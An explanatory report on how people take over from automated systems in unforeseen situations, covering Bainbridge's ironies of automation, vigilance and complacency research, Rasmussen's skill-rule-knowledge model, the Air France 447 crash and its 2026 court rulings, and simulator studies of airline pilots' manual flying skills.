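# Human takeover from automated systems in unanticipated situations, and the skills it requires

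## What it means to take over from an automated system

A takeover happens when a person takes on a task, or a decision within a task, that an automated system was performing. An airline pilot takes over when the autopilot disconnects and she starts flying by hand. A chemical plant operator takes over when he switches a malfunctioning control loop to manual and adjusts the valve himself. Often the system issues a takeover request, a signal that a person must act, usually within a stated time. In a silent failure, the system gives no signal, and someone has to notice unaided that it has stopped working properly.

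Between takeovers, the work is mostly supervisory control, which means watching and directing the automation without performing the task directly. Most shifts demand very little. The demanding ones tend to be those when equipment fails in a way its designers did not foresee. The hardest of these events are unstructured emergencies, which no procedure fully covers, so people must work out both what is wrong and what to do.

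Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, still argue about this arrangement in terms that come from Lisanne Bainbridge's five-page paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers who think operators are unreliable try to engineer them out. But designers can automate only what they know how to specify, which leaves operators with what Bainbridge called "an arbitrary collection of tasks". Operators have to monitor whether the automatic system is working. When it isn't, they have to call someone more experienced or take over themselves, which means stabilizing the process by hand and diagnosing the fault. Bainbridge argued that automation weakens the abilities these tasks require.

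### How automation erodes the ability to take over

Bainbridge began with manual skill. When experienced process operators move a plant from one output level to another, they make few adjustments and the output changes smoothly. Novices overshoot, and the output oscillates around the target. Physical skills decay without use, especially the judgement of how large a correction to make and when, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may now perform like a novice. When he takes over, something in the plant has already gone wrong and needs unusual handling, and his own corrections may set the plant oscillating. He then cannot easily tell whether the swings on his instruments come from the fault or from his corrections, and damping them is extra work. Bainbridge concluded that a person taking over should be more skilled and less busy than average.

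Knowledge of the process also fades without use. People easily recall what they use often; Bainbridge illustrated this by asking readers to think of a school subject they had once passed an exam in and not thought about since. Operators acquire this knowledge by trying things and seeing what happens. They mostly don't retain classroom theory taught without practical exercises, because they have no framework to fit it into. Former manual operators monitored the automated plants of 1983, and Bainbridge reported a worry that the plants were relying on skills the next generation would not have.

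The person taking over also needs situation awareness, which means knowing the current state of the plant and its surroundings, and where they are heading. Operators in manual control keep in mind the predictions they have made, the decisions they have taken and the things they expect to need shortly, rather than a list of readings. This knowledge takes time to build up, and manual operators used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over quickly doesn't have that time and must act on minimal information.

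### Watching for rare events

Bainbridge thought that an operator who only monitors, and calls a supervisor when something looks wrong, was worse off than one who also has to take over, and she had wartime research to draw on. In 1943 the British Air Force commissioned Norman Mackworth to find out why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the laboratory task he devised. Observers watched something like a clock hand sweep round a blank white background and reported its occasional double jumps. Over a two-hour watch, their detection rate dropped steeply in the first thirty minutes and more gently after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, vigilance being the ability to monitor for rare but critical events. It can set in within five minutes on more demanding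 tasks, according to research cited in *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time*.

Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent the decline in vigilance. In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of this research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) note that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or eliminated it. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, so rules that tell supervisors to remain alert at all times may do little to prevent the decline.

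Researchers still dispute what declines during a long watch. Signal detection theory separates an observer's sensitivity from the criterion, which is how much evidence the observer wants before reporting a signal. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the distributions of evidence with and without a signal, measured in standard deviations. Either a fall in d′ or a stricter criterion would reduce detections. In experiments published in 1963, Broadbent and Gregory found a stricter criterion and a steady d′, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a falling d′. Klein and Feltmate argue for a third possibility, that people stop attending for stretches of the watch. Correct reports and false alarms then both fall, which in the statistics can look like a mixture of lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion. Recent experiments that Hemmerich and colleagues review give more support to a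 stricter criterion and lapses of attention than to lost sensitivity. The underlying cause is also disputed. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* contrasts the leading theory, in which long tasks drain a limited pool of attention, with one based on mind-wandering. The answer would matter in a control room, because an operator whose mind has drifted needs an alarm that brings back his attention, whereas one who has grown reluctant to report doubtful signs may need to know that he won't be penalized for a false alarm.

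Bainbridge concluded that people cannot reliably watch for unlikely faults, so automatic alarms must do it. But someone must still notice when the alarm system fails. Making operators keep a log does not ensure this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Checking the computer's decisions is even harder. The computer is there because it decides faster than a person and weighs more variables, so nobody can verify in real time that it is following its rules. A person can at most judge whether the results look acceptable, and it's unclear why human judgement should be good enough for that if it was not good enough to make the decisions.

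Real operators, unlike Mackworth's observers, usually have other things to do, and this produces automation complacency, which means checking a system too little because it has usually worked. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that complacency occurs when several tasks compete for the operator's attention, so it affects busy people as well as bored ones. Automation bias is a related problem in which the operator follows an automated aid when it is wrong, or misses what it fails to flag. An operator who no longer checks the pressure trend because the controller has held the pressure steady for months is complacent. An operator who sees the pressure climbing but accepts the computer's "normal" status is showing automation bias.

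### Processes that can stop and processes that cannot

How much of this matters depends on what happens if nobody controls the system. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, Bainbridge advised doing it automatically and letting people investigate afterwards. An aircraft can't be shut down in flight, so someone or something has to keep it stable while the crew find out what is wrong. The same is true of plants that are too complex or too costly to stop.

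The speed of a failure also affects what an operator can do. If a process can safely be left alone for several minutes, an operator has time to think and can shut it down by hand. Some failures in a pressurised water reactor run their course within seconds and without warning, so even an operator who had followed every reading could not respond in time. Bainbridge held that such a process needs a reliable automatic response whatever it costs, and that nobody should build the plant if no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. When a failure develops at a speed between these extremes, an operator can "buy time" with drilled manual responses. These require frequent practice on a realistic simulator, and enough understanding of the system to be sure that the drills cover every category of failure.

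Operators of an unreliable plant get some of this practice in their normal work, because frequent alarms keep them controlling the process and thinking about it all day. Operators who almost never have to intervene learn almost nothing this way. Bainbridge therefore suggested, as "perhaps the final irony", that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

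### The stages of a takeover

A takeover has several parts, and a person can be good at one and poor at another. In 2021, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a general method for estimating how likely people are to fail at a safety task. The method divides performance into detection, understanding, decision-making, action and coordination between teams. One of its examples is a ruptured steam generator tube, which lets radioactive water from the reactor circuit leak into the water that makes steam for the turbine.

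The operator first has to notice that something is wrong. Experienced crews have some idea what to look for, and this affects what they see, even when an alarm is sounding. Understanding the problem is harder, since no single instrument shows a tube rupture. The operator has to combine radiation readings from the steam line, water levels and other signs. The water level may mislead, because the automatic level controller keeps it within its normal band. Bainbridge had warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it until it is past controlling. Diagnosis therefore depends on knowing how the plant's parts affect one another. An operator with that knowledge also checks, for instance, whether the water flowing into the steam generator still matches the steam flowing out.

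Deciding may mean picking the right procedure, adapting one that nearly fits or, in a novel situation, improvising a plan from knowledge of the plant. People under pressure seldom compare all their options. According to the NRC, which draws on field studies of firefighters, pilots, soldiers and reactor crews, they think of the most typical solution, imagine carrying it out, and then adopt it, change it or replace it with another. This is quick, but its known weaknesses include favouring the first idea that comes to mind and seeking evidence that supports it.

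Acting requires manual control. In a control room this may only mean turning a switch, but outside it can mean opening a valve by hand or hauling equipment through a flood. The NRC counts checking the result as the last step of acting, but in a takeover it deserves separate attention because, as Bainbridge pointed out, a person out of practice has trouble telling the system's misbehaviour from his own. Every stage also requires coordination. A control room crew must agree on what is happening, and in a large emergency they must also work with field operators and a technical support centre who see different things.

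The NRC uses one formula to combine the risk of errors in these stages with the risk of running out of time. If *P*ₜ is the probability of failing because the action takes longer than the time available, and *P*c is the probability of failing through an error in one of the stages, the overall probability of failure is 1 − (1 − *P*ₜ)(1 − *P*c). With invented values of 10 per cent for *P*ₜ and 20 per cent for *P*c, a crew would fail 28 per cent of the time. More training in diagnosis lowers *P*c, but a crew with too little time to act will still fail.

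### Skills, rules and knowledge

An unforeseen event is much harder to handle than a rare one that somebody has planned for. The most widely used explanation comes from Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, who distinguished three kinds of behaviour in *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983). Skill-based behaviour is smooth and needs no conscious control, like riding a bicycle. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a familiar situation and applies a stored rule, which may come from experience, a colleague or a written procedure. Knowledge-based behaviour is needed when no stored rule fits the situation. The person has to state the goal, think up possible plans, and test them against a mental model of how the system works or by trial and error.

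Rasmussen illustrated the difference with a flowmeter. An operator relying on skill holds the flow at a set point by following the needle and correcting as it drifts. An operator relying on rules treats the reading as a cue. If the valve is open and the reading is off, he adjusts the flow; if the valve is closed and the meter still shows a flow, he recalibrates the meter. Suppose he has recalibrated it and it still shows a flow through the closed valve. He has no rule left to apply, so he has to think about what could be happening in the pipes, perhaps a leak. The reading is the same, but he must use it differently, and Rasmussen thought that people find this change difficult.

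The operators at Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania reactor that partly melted down in 1979, described the difficulty to Congress in testimony that Rasmussen quoted. One had taken a high reading on a level gauge to mean too much water in the system, as it did in the emergency procedure, but the reactor was losing coolant. The procedure covered only the accidents the designers had anticipated. Another operator said the crew kept trying to work out which procedure to follow, when nobody had written one for what was happening.

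A rule records what worked before, so it cannot be used to predict how a system will respond to a new kind of disturbance. That requires reasoning from causes, which is slow and fragile. People can hold only a few elements of a problem in mind. Rasmussen wrote that they prefer chains of simple steps and rarely go back to try another approach. They often have to reason while doing skilled manual work, which is an argument for leaving some automation running. Bainbridge cites a study by Johannsen and Rouse in which pilots using an autopilot reported more planning during aircraft emergencies, presumably because they did not also have to fly. They reported less planning in abnormal conditions outside the aircraft, perhaps because the autopilot was dealing with those conditions.

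Training for this third kind of behaviour is difficult because nobody can simulate an unknown fault. Even when engineers have predicted a fault, they may not know how the system would behave if the fault has never happened. Bainbridge therefore argued that training should teach general strategies instead of specific responses. An instructor can stage improbable faults that the trainee doesn't know about, and the trainee can practise solving problems with the information available. Teaching operators to recognise a list of faults is not enough, and neither is relying on procedures, because the operator is there to fill the gaps in them. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but she offered no trial showing that such training carries over to a real emergency.

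### Out of the loop, or out of practice

People who struggle in a takeover may lack information or ability, and writers on automation often confuse the two. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025), a review of 52 papers, uses the term "skill decay" for people becoming less aware of their situation, and so less ready to take control, as automation improves. It is better to use two terms. A person is out of the loop when she lacks situation awareness because automation has been doing the work. Deskilling is the loss of a person's ability to do a task unaided because automation has replaced the practice. The NRC similarly distinguishes people's knowledge, which is fairly static during an event, from their understanding of the situation, which they build and revise as the event unfolds.

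An operator who takes over from an automated system may be out of the loop or deskilled. A captain with thousands of hours of hand flying is out of the loop if she is doing paperwork when the autopilot disconnects. She will probably manage if she has a minute and a clear display, so the remedies are earlier warnings, displays that show what the automation has been doing, and time to catch up. An operator who has followed every reading all night but has not controlled the plant by hand for three years is deskilled, and only practice will restore his skills. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator sessions where that suggestion is "laughable". Researchers have since tested how far airline pilots' skills fade.

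Someone who knows a system well knows where to look first, and so gets back into the loop faster. Vu and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which people who have lost the skill to take over depend even more on the automation. Operators may also anticipate this problem. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. She took this to show how much skill matters to people, partly because skilled operators know they can cope if they have to.

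Both problems plausibly grow with the degree of automation, meaning how much of a task the machine does. Vu and colleagues summarise a common scheme that divides automation into four types (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and grades it on a ten-level scale. A dashboard is low on such a scale and a driverless car is near the top. Researchers disagree about how much a higher degree of automation worsens takeovers.

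### Human variability as an asset

Most of this literature describes the human as a component that deteriorates. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, think the whole field has this backwards. They trace the view to the psychologist Paul Fitts, who in 1951 compared people with machines to decide which should do what, and found people more fallible. Ever since, they argue, specialists have treated the variability of human performance as a defect to be reduced through training, procedures, design and automation. Hollnagel and Dekker call this variability "an indispensable asset", because work never happens exactly as its planners imagine, and somebody has to adjust for the difference.

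One of their examples comes from operating theatres. Anaesthesia teams received a new system for monitoring patients during heart surgery, but its default setup did not let them follow rapid changes in blood pressure. Before every operation, they had to plug in cables, label channels and call up a particular window. They came to call this the "normal" screen, though somebody had to rebuild it each time, and an outsider would have seen only equipment that worked. The gap between what people are given and what the work requires is widest in an unanticipated emergency, where they have no script at all. Hollnagel and Dekker cite research suggesting that in such situations departing from the rules can be safer than following them.

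Their other main case is the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing insisted that pilots of earlier 737s required no extra training, and did not tell them about software that could push the nose down. Hollnagel and Dekker argue that the pilots had no suitable script for what followed. However, the existing checklist for a runaway stabiliser applied, and a Lion Air crew had used the cutout switches it calls for to stop the nose-down commands the day before the first crash. But a crew had to recognise the problem before using the checklist, which was harder without knowing that the software existed. The case supports part of their argument, but it also shows that variability is of most use to people who understand what they are dealing with, and Bainbridge's paper is about how automation takes that understanding away. She had also anticipated part of their objection, since she thought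 it absurd to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence.

Hollnagel and Dekker argue from cases and do not count how often departures from procedure prevent accidents and how often they cause them. They accept that variability has to stay within "acceptable limits", but don't say how to set those limits. They do establish that accident reports are a lopsided record of human performance, because people rarely write up the workarounds that keep a system running every day. They suggest that designers ask the people doing the job about their work, including what the stupidest thing is that management asks them to do.

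## Air France 447: four minutes of manual flight

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The autopilot had disconnected 4 minutes and 23 seconds earlier, after ice crystals had probably blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. About a minute after the disconnection, every speed display was correct again. By then the pilots had climbed steeply and the aircraft was stalling, but they never recognised the stall.

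Search teams took almost two years to find the flight recorders, 3,900 metres down. France's air accident investigators, the BEA, then reconstructed the flight almost second by second. The BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) also compares this crew with others who had lost their airspeed readings in similar conditions, which helps to separate the pilots' mistakes from difficulties with the aircraft that any crew would have faced.

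### The crew before the failure

The flight was long enough to need a third pilot, so that each could rest. The captain left the cockpit to rest at about 2:02 UTC, as the aircraft began to cross the belt of storms near the equator. Most of the airline's captains rested at that point in the flight.

The captain left two co-pilots in charge. The pilot flying, in the right-hand seat, was 32 and had 2,936 flying hours. The captain had implicitly made him deputy, although the monitoring pilot on the left was 37, with 6,547 hours and more than five times as much experience on this type of aircraft. The pilot flying had repeatedly raised the storms with the captain and wanted to climb above the cloud, but the captain had not given him a clear plan. At about 2:08 the co-pilots turned 12 degrees left, probably to avoid weather on the radar, and slowed to about 80 per cent of the speed of sound. Nothing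 on the voice recording suggests that either was drowsy.

### Why the autopilot disconnected

An airliner calculates its airspeed from two pressures. A Pitot probe, a small tube facing forwards, measures the pressure of the oncoming air, and other sensors measure the pressure of the surrounding air. The A330 has three heated Pitot probes. In some high-altitude clouds, ice crystals enter a probe faster than the heater can melt them. The measured pressure then drops, and so does the indicated speed. In the BEA's worked example, an aircraft flying at 272 knots shows 97 knots. The altitude reading also falls by about 300 feet, because the computers use the Mach number to correct it. Such blockages usually clear within a minute or two.

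The autopilot can't work without consistent speeds, so it disconnected. A few seconds later the autothrust, which controls the engines, did the same.

The flight controls also changed. An A330 pilot moves a sidestick, and computers translate the movement into positions of the control surfaces. In their usual mode, called normal law, the computers limit the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing. Lift increases with this angle up to a maximum, beyond which the wing stalls and lift falls. This limit prevents a stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. When the airspeed readings became unreliable, the computers switched to alternate law, which has no such limit and relies on an audible stall warning. In this mode, the sidestick also controlled roll more directly than the pilots were used to.

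The crew heard the autopilot alarm, a clear takeover request. But neither the alarm nor the first messages on their screen indicated that the airspeed was the problem.

### From disconnection to impact

The autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05 UTC. The times below count from that moment, in minutes and seconds, and some are approximate.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The autopilot disconnects at 35,000 feet. The pilot flying says he has the controls, corrects a roll to the right and pulls the nose up. |
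| 0:05–0:08 | The stall warning sounds twice, for less than a second each time. |
| 0:11 | The monitoring pilot says "we've lost the speeds". The nose is rising towards 11 degrees. |
| 0:20–0:31 | The monitoring pilot notices the climb and asks his colleague several times to descend. The nose comes down somewhat, but the climb continues. |
| 0:31 | The left-hand speed display recovers and shows 223 knots, about 50 knots less than before the climb. |
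| 0:46 | The stall warning starts again at about 37,500 feet and sounds for 54 seconds. The pilot flying selects maximum thrust and pulls the nose up. |
| 1:01 | All three speed displays agree, at 185 knots. The aircraft peaks at about 38,000 feet. |
| 1:32 | The monitoring pilot takes control. The pilot flying takes it back almost at once, without saying so. |
| 1:37 | The captain returns. Soon afterwards the measured speeds become invalid and the stall warning stops. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. |
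| 2:12 | The pilot flying lowers the nose. The speeds become valid and the stall warning returns. |
| 3:27 | The pilot flying says they are about to reach 10,000 feet. |
| 3:42 | Both pilots move their sidesticks at the same time. |
| 4:12 | The ground proximity warning sounds. |
| 4:23 | The recordings end, with the nose 16 degrees up. |

When the autopilot disconnected, a gust rolled the aircraft about 8 degrees to the right. The pilot flying overcorrected, moving the stick almost from one stop to the other, and the wings rocked. He also pulled back on the stick, and the aircraft was soon climbing at up to 7,000 feet a minute. The engines could not sustain that climb in the thin air, so the aircraft lost speed as it gained height. In the BEA's simulation of the same seconds without any stick input, the aircraft gradually rolled to one side, but its height and pitch changed little.

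Recovering from a stall means lowering the nose to reduce the angle of attack. The pilot at the controls mostly held the nose up, and within a minute of the start of the continuous stall warning, the angle of attack had passed 40 degrees. The attitude display would not have made this obvious, because it shows where the nose points relative to the horizon. The nose was never more than about 15 degrees up at this stage, but the aircraft was falling so steeply that the air met the wings from far below. The A330 did not display the angle of attack to its pilots.

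The stall warning then stopped. The sensors that measure the angle of attack need enough airflow to work, so when all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots, the computers treat the angle as invalid and silence the warning, mainly to prevent false alarms. Deep in the stall, the measured speeds fell below that limit. When the pilot flying lowered the nose, they rose above it and the warning came back. Lowering the nose was correct, but a pilot who took the silence as a sign of safety would have learned to do the wrong thing. The warning restarted ten times after the captain's return, and the BEA matched two of these restarts to nose-up inputs. Nobody in the cockpit mentioned the stall warning, so the recordings can't show whether the pilot flying learned this.

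Ice had also cut short the two stall warnings in the first ten seconds. The angle of attack that triggers the warning depends on the Mach number, and at cruising speed it is only about 1.5 degrees above the normal angle. With all three probes blocked, the calculated Mach number fell so low that the threshold rose to about 10 degrees. The crew therefore heard only brief parts of the warnings, which were the first real sign of danger, and the monitoring pilot asked what the sound was.

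### What the crew lacked

Neither co-pilot had practised flying by hand at high altitude. They had experienced stalls in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions for an earlier Airbus, at about 10,000 feet or below, and had known the warning was coming. Pilots training at those altitudes learned to apply full thrust and lower the nose, and expected to lose little altitude. At 37,500 feet the engines have little thrust in reserve, so the aircraft has to descend to regain speed. The BEA thought the pilot flying may have remembered a nose-up angle of 12.5 degrees from the stall procedure for take-off. His early overcorrections closely resemble those Bainbridge expected from an operator who lacked practice.

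The crew noticed the loss of airspeed within 11 seconds but did not connect it with the procedure for it. That procedure has pilots switch off the automatic systems and then hold a pitch angle and thrust setting from a table, which keeps the aircraft safe without a speed reading. Both co-pilots had practised it in a simulator within the previous six months. In the exercise, however, the fault occurred soon after take-off, the aircraft stayed in normal law, and there were no alarms or failure messages, whereas over the Atlantic there were several of each. In Rasmussen's terms, they had learned the rule with different cues. The pilot flying probably suspected that they were going too fast. He said he had the impression that they "have speed", cut the thrust to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes.

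The two pilots had no shared plan either. The pilot flying never said what altitude or pitch he was aiming for. The monitoring pilot told him to descend without giving him a target, then went back to diagnosing the failure. He also switched the source of his colleague's speed display just as the original source was about to recover, which prolonged the false reading. Each sidestick is hard to see from the opposite seat, particularly at night. Air France gave co-pilots no specific training in running the cockpit without a captain. When the captain came back, his colleagues could tell him only that they had lost control and had tried everything. He had missed the climb and had to work out the situation from instrument readings that were by then partly invalid.

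The crew also lacked time to recover from surprise. The BEA called the shock of the sudden disconnection the "startle effect", and considered surprise in the first three seconds normal for any pilot. Startle could explain why the first stick movements were so abrupt, but it explains less well why the climb continued for most of a minute. The investigators could only list possible reasons for the climb. The pilot flying may have been absorbed in levelling the wings, have been acting half-consciously on his earlier wish to climb, or have had no attention left for the aircraft's pitch. Later experiments have tested how much surprise degrades pilots' performance.

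The continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. The BEA thought that by 2:12 UTC, less than two minutes after the disconnection, only an extremely determined crew who understood the situation could perhaps have recovered. The crew therefore had little chance of recovering for most of the four minutes.

### Had the pilots forgotten how to fly?

A common explanation of the accident is that automation had made these pilots forget how to fly. The best evidence for this is their handling of the aircraft, which would have stayed near its altitude if nobody had touched the stick. An internal Air France review in 2006, which the BEA quotes, also found that the piloting abilities of long-haul pilots were sometimes weak.

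A competing explanation, also supported by plenty of evidence, is that the pilots were misled by cockpit displays and alerts. The altitude display falsely showed a loss of more than 300 feet, which may have prompted the first pull on the stick. The central screen listed a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have suggested that overspeed was the danger. An alert for leaving the assigned altitude sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning. The flight directors, bars on the main display that show a pilot how to steer, vanished and reappeared several times. When the aircraft began to stall, they were indicating a climb of 1,400 feet a minute, and the pilot flying seems to have followed them.

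Given the order of events, these traps do more to explain why the crew failed to recover than why they got into trouble. The bars began to show a climb as their target about 20 seconds in, when the aircraft was already climbing fast. The stall warning sounded for 54 seconds before going silent, and the speed displays were correct for more than half a minute of that time.

The BEA studied 13 earlier cases in which A330s or closely related A340s had lost reliable airspeed readings while cruising. None of those crews applied the airspeed procedure, and four did not identify the problem. The stall warning sounded in nine cases. In a partly overlapping set of crew accounts, many pilots said they had found the warning inconsistent with what they saw. Failing to apply the procedure and distrusting the warning were therefore common reactions, so they are hard to blame on the weaknesses of the Flight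 447 crew.

But all 13 aircraft stayed within their safe limits. Apart from deliberate descents, their altitude varied by no more than about a thousand feet. The crews mostly held the aircraft's attitude or descended, and waited for the speed readings to return. A further case, a TAM flight in 2003, came closer to disaster. Both pilots pulled the nose up, one of them as far as the stick would go, and set off the stall warning several times. Each time they pushed the nose firmly down, and their altitude varied by less than 600 feet. The recorders on these flights did not capture some of the relevant speeds and angles, so the comparison is rough. It still suggests that startled pilots may pull up, and that the crew of flight 447 differed in continuing to do so.

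The BEA's account of the pilots' training suggests that they had never acquired much of the skill they needed, so deskilling cannot explain its absence. Autopilots flew the cruise, simulators did not reproduce a full stall faithfully, and instructors demonstrated the approach to a stall at low altitude to trainees who were expecting it. The pilot flying held a glider licence, so he had presumably learned early on to lower the nose in a stall, and he may well have been able to do so if he had known he was in one. The most plausible account is that a pilot with no practice at that altitude made a handling error, and the displays and warnings then made it hard for him or his colleagues to see what the error had done.

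### Known incidents and the court cases

Air France and Airbus knew about this failure before the accident. Between May 2008 and March 2009, Air France pilots reported nine cases of unreliable airspeed on A330s and A340s, and the airline later found six more in its flight data. It asked Airbus several times for a cause and a remedy. In November 2008 it sent its pilots a description of the incidents but did not repeat the procedure for unreliable airspeed. In April 2009 it decided to replace the probes on all its A330s and A340s. The first batch arrived six days before the crash, but the aircraft used for flight 447 still had the old type.

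Airbus had classed a sudden loss of airspeed as "major", the second-lowest of four grades of severity. According to the BEA, this grade was based on the assumption that crews were trained in the procedure. Airbus had also told Air France that the steps pilots memorise were only for when safety was compromised, which it said was not the case in cruise. Europe's aviation safety agency reviewed the incidents and in March 2009 saw no need to make new probes mandatory. The safety case thus depended on pilots taking over as the manual described, but crews in the recorded incidents had coped in other ways. The BEA made 41 recommendations, covering pilot training, simulators, cockpit design, and search and rescue. Regulators later changed the rules on training.

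The BEA investigates to improve safety and does not assign blame. The French courts had to decide whether Air France and Airbus were guilty of involuntary manslaughter, and they disagreed about causation. A lower court acquitted both companies in April 2023, finding some "imprudence" but no indisputable causal link to the accident, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). The Paris Court of Appeal heard the case again in late 2025 and convicted both on 21 May 2026. It held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to Dawn's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026), and fined each the maximum of €225,000.

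The appeal court called the crash a "foretold catastrophe". It held that the companies could have prevented it by dealing sooner with known risks, including iced probes and inadequate pilot training, according to the aviation magazine Airways. Poor training was one of the grounds for the ruling, so the court treated the crew's lack of preparation as a failing of the companies, though this does not mean that the pilots flew well. Both companies said they would appeal, Newsday (2026) reported, which could prolong the case for years.

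## Tests of airline pilots' skills, and the rules on practice

One crew's mistakes can't show how well airline pilots in general cope without automation, so researchers have put working pilots in simulators, switched the automation off and recorded how they flew. Most pilots steer well enough even if they seldom practise. They do much worse at keeping track of a flight without the computer and at dealing with a failure they haven't been told to expect.

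### Hand-flying and recent practice

Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from one airline in a simulator shortly after their regular licence check. The pilots flew on one engine in a crosswind, without autopilot, autothrottle or flight director, and followed an instrument landing system, whose radio beams mark the line and slope down to the runway. Low cloud then hid the runway, so they had to give up the landing and climb away (a missed approach). The simulator recorded how steadily they held their path and speed, and how much they moved the controls. Ebbatson and three colleagues published a journal article on the work in 2010.

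Examiners rated the handling of 78 per cent of the pilots as desirable and the rest as tolerable but notably weaker. Pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the previous month kept a steadier airspeed on the approach, but total flying hours did not predict how well a pilot flew. The pilots had flown three approaches by hand that month on average, with a range from none to ten. After allowing for total hours, the correlation between recent approaches and variation in speed was −0.44, so recent practice accounted for about a fifth of the differences between pilots on this measure. Pilots with more recent practice also moved the controls less, as Bainbridge would have expected of skilled operators.

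Ebbatson concluded that recent practice matters more than years spent in older, less automated aircraft. His evidence for that comparison is weaker than it looks. Out of roughly seventy measures of flying, he reports twelve significant links with recent practice and six with career experience. But the probabilities he gives imply that he used a one-sided test for recent practice and a stricter, two-sided test for career experience. With the two-sided test for both, only five of the links with recent practice would remain significant. Still, one of those five is the link with airspeed, whereas career experience did not predict how well pilots held their speed or path.

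Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, compared a larger group of 126 pilots, whom a European airline's rostering department picked at random from its short-haul and long-haul fleets. Long-haul pilots make few landings because each flight is long, so the two fleets differed greatly in recent practice.

| Group | Pilots | Average flying hours | Average years since flight school | Average landings in past 30 days |
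|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 3,438 | 5.8 | 16.1 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 11,276 | 18.1 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 7,204 | 12.2 | 2.4 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 14,969 | 24.4 | 3.5 |

Each pilot flew a ten-minute approach to Munich in gusty wind and light rain, with cloud down to 270 feet. The autopilot and flight director failed eight minutes before touchdown. The long-haul pilots, who included the captains with nearly 15,000 hours, strayed further from the beams. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total hours, hours on the aircraft type or years since flight school.

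On the same flights, some pilots corrected every small drift from the beam, while others flew a smooth path slightly to one side of it. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), in *Stirring the Pot*, found that short-haul pilots mostly kept correcting their height in 78 per cent of cases, against 57 per cent for long-haul pilots. Pilots who moved the sidestick along one axis at a time stayed closer to the beams. Instructors recommend this on Airbus aircraft, whose computers make up for the lift lost in a turn, so the pilot doesn't have to pull back while banking.

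The short-haul pilots flew an A320 simulator and the long-haul pilots an A340. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, but Haslbeck and colleagues acknowledge that the aircraft may still explain part of the difference. A long-haul pilot would also land only a few times a month even if the aircraft had no autopilot, so the result is better evidence about infrequent practice than about automation.

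Neither comparison shows whether the weaker pilots were good enough. In Gillen's *Diminishing Skills?* (2010), airline pilots' basic instrument flying fell below the standard for their own licence. They had also overrated their skills. Ebbatson's pilots were less confident, and 77 per cent thought that flying a highly automated aircraft had weakened their manual skills.

### Steering outlasts keeping track

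In an experiment published in 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still read the instruments and work the controls, but they had become much worse at remembering procedures, picturing where the aircraft was and doing mental arithmetic. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, cite a 1998 review by Arthur and colleagues, which found a similar pattern across skills in general. Without practice, people lose skill faster in tasks that depend on thinking or accuracy than in physical tasks.

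Automation now does much of airline pilots' work. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested how this had affected the flying skills of 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flight hours.

The sixteen pilots flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach by hand, both with and without the flight director. Straying more than 10 knots or 300 feet from a target, or running off the scale of the course indicator, counted as an error. The pilots mostly steered well and made few errors on the approach. Those who left the beams quickly noticed and broke off the landing. They had more trouble with speed, missing 14 of 64 speed targets when flying the missed approach by hand. Only two of the sixteen ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off.

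The pilots navigated much less well. A flight management computer normally holds the whole route, guides the aircraft from one waypoint to the next and shows its position on a map. Casner and colleagues took the computer away and had the pilots navigate by radio beacons, a skill they had all learned but no longer practised. All but one tuned the beacon correctly, so they had not forgotten how to use the equipment. But seven were miles off in judging or reaching the point for abandoning the landing, six did not fly the published heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Four read a lower altitude aloud from the chart and then failed to descend to it. Only one pilot made no errors. Most of the serious mistakes came from losing track of where the aircraft was and what had to happen next.

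The researchers also introduced three instrument faults, after secretly disabling the system that warns of them.

| Fault | Remarked on a problem | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% strayed from their altitude |
| Heading indicator skewed | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% strayed from their heading |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% set off the stall warning |

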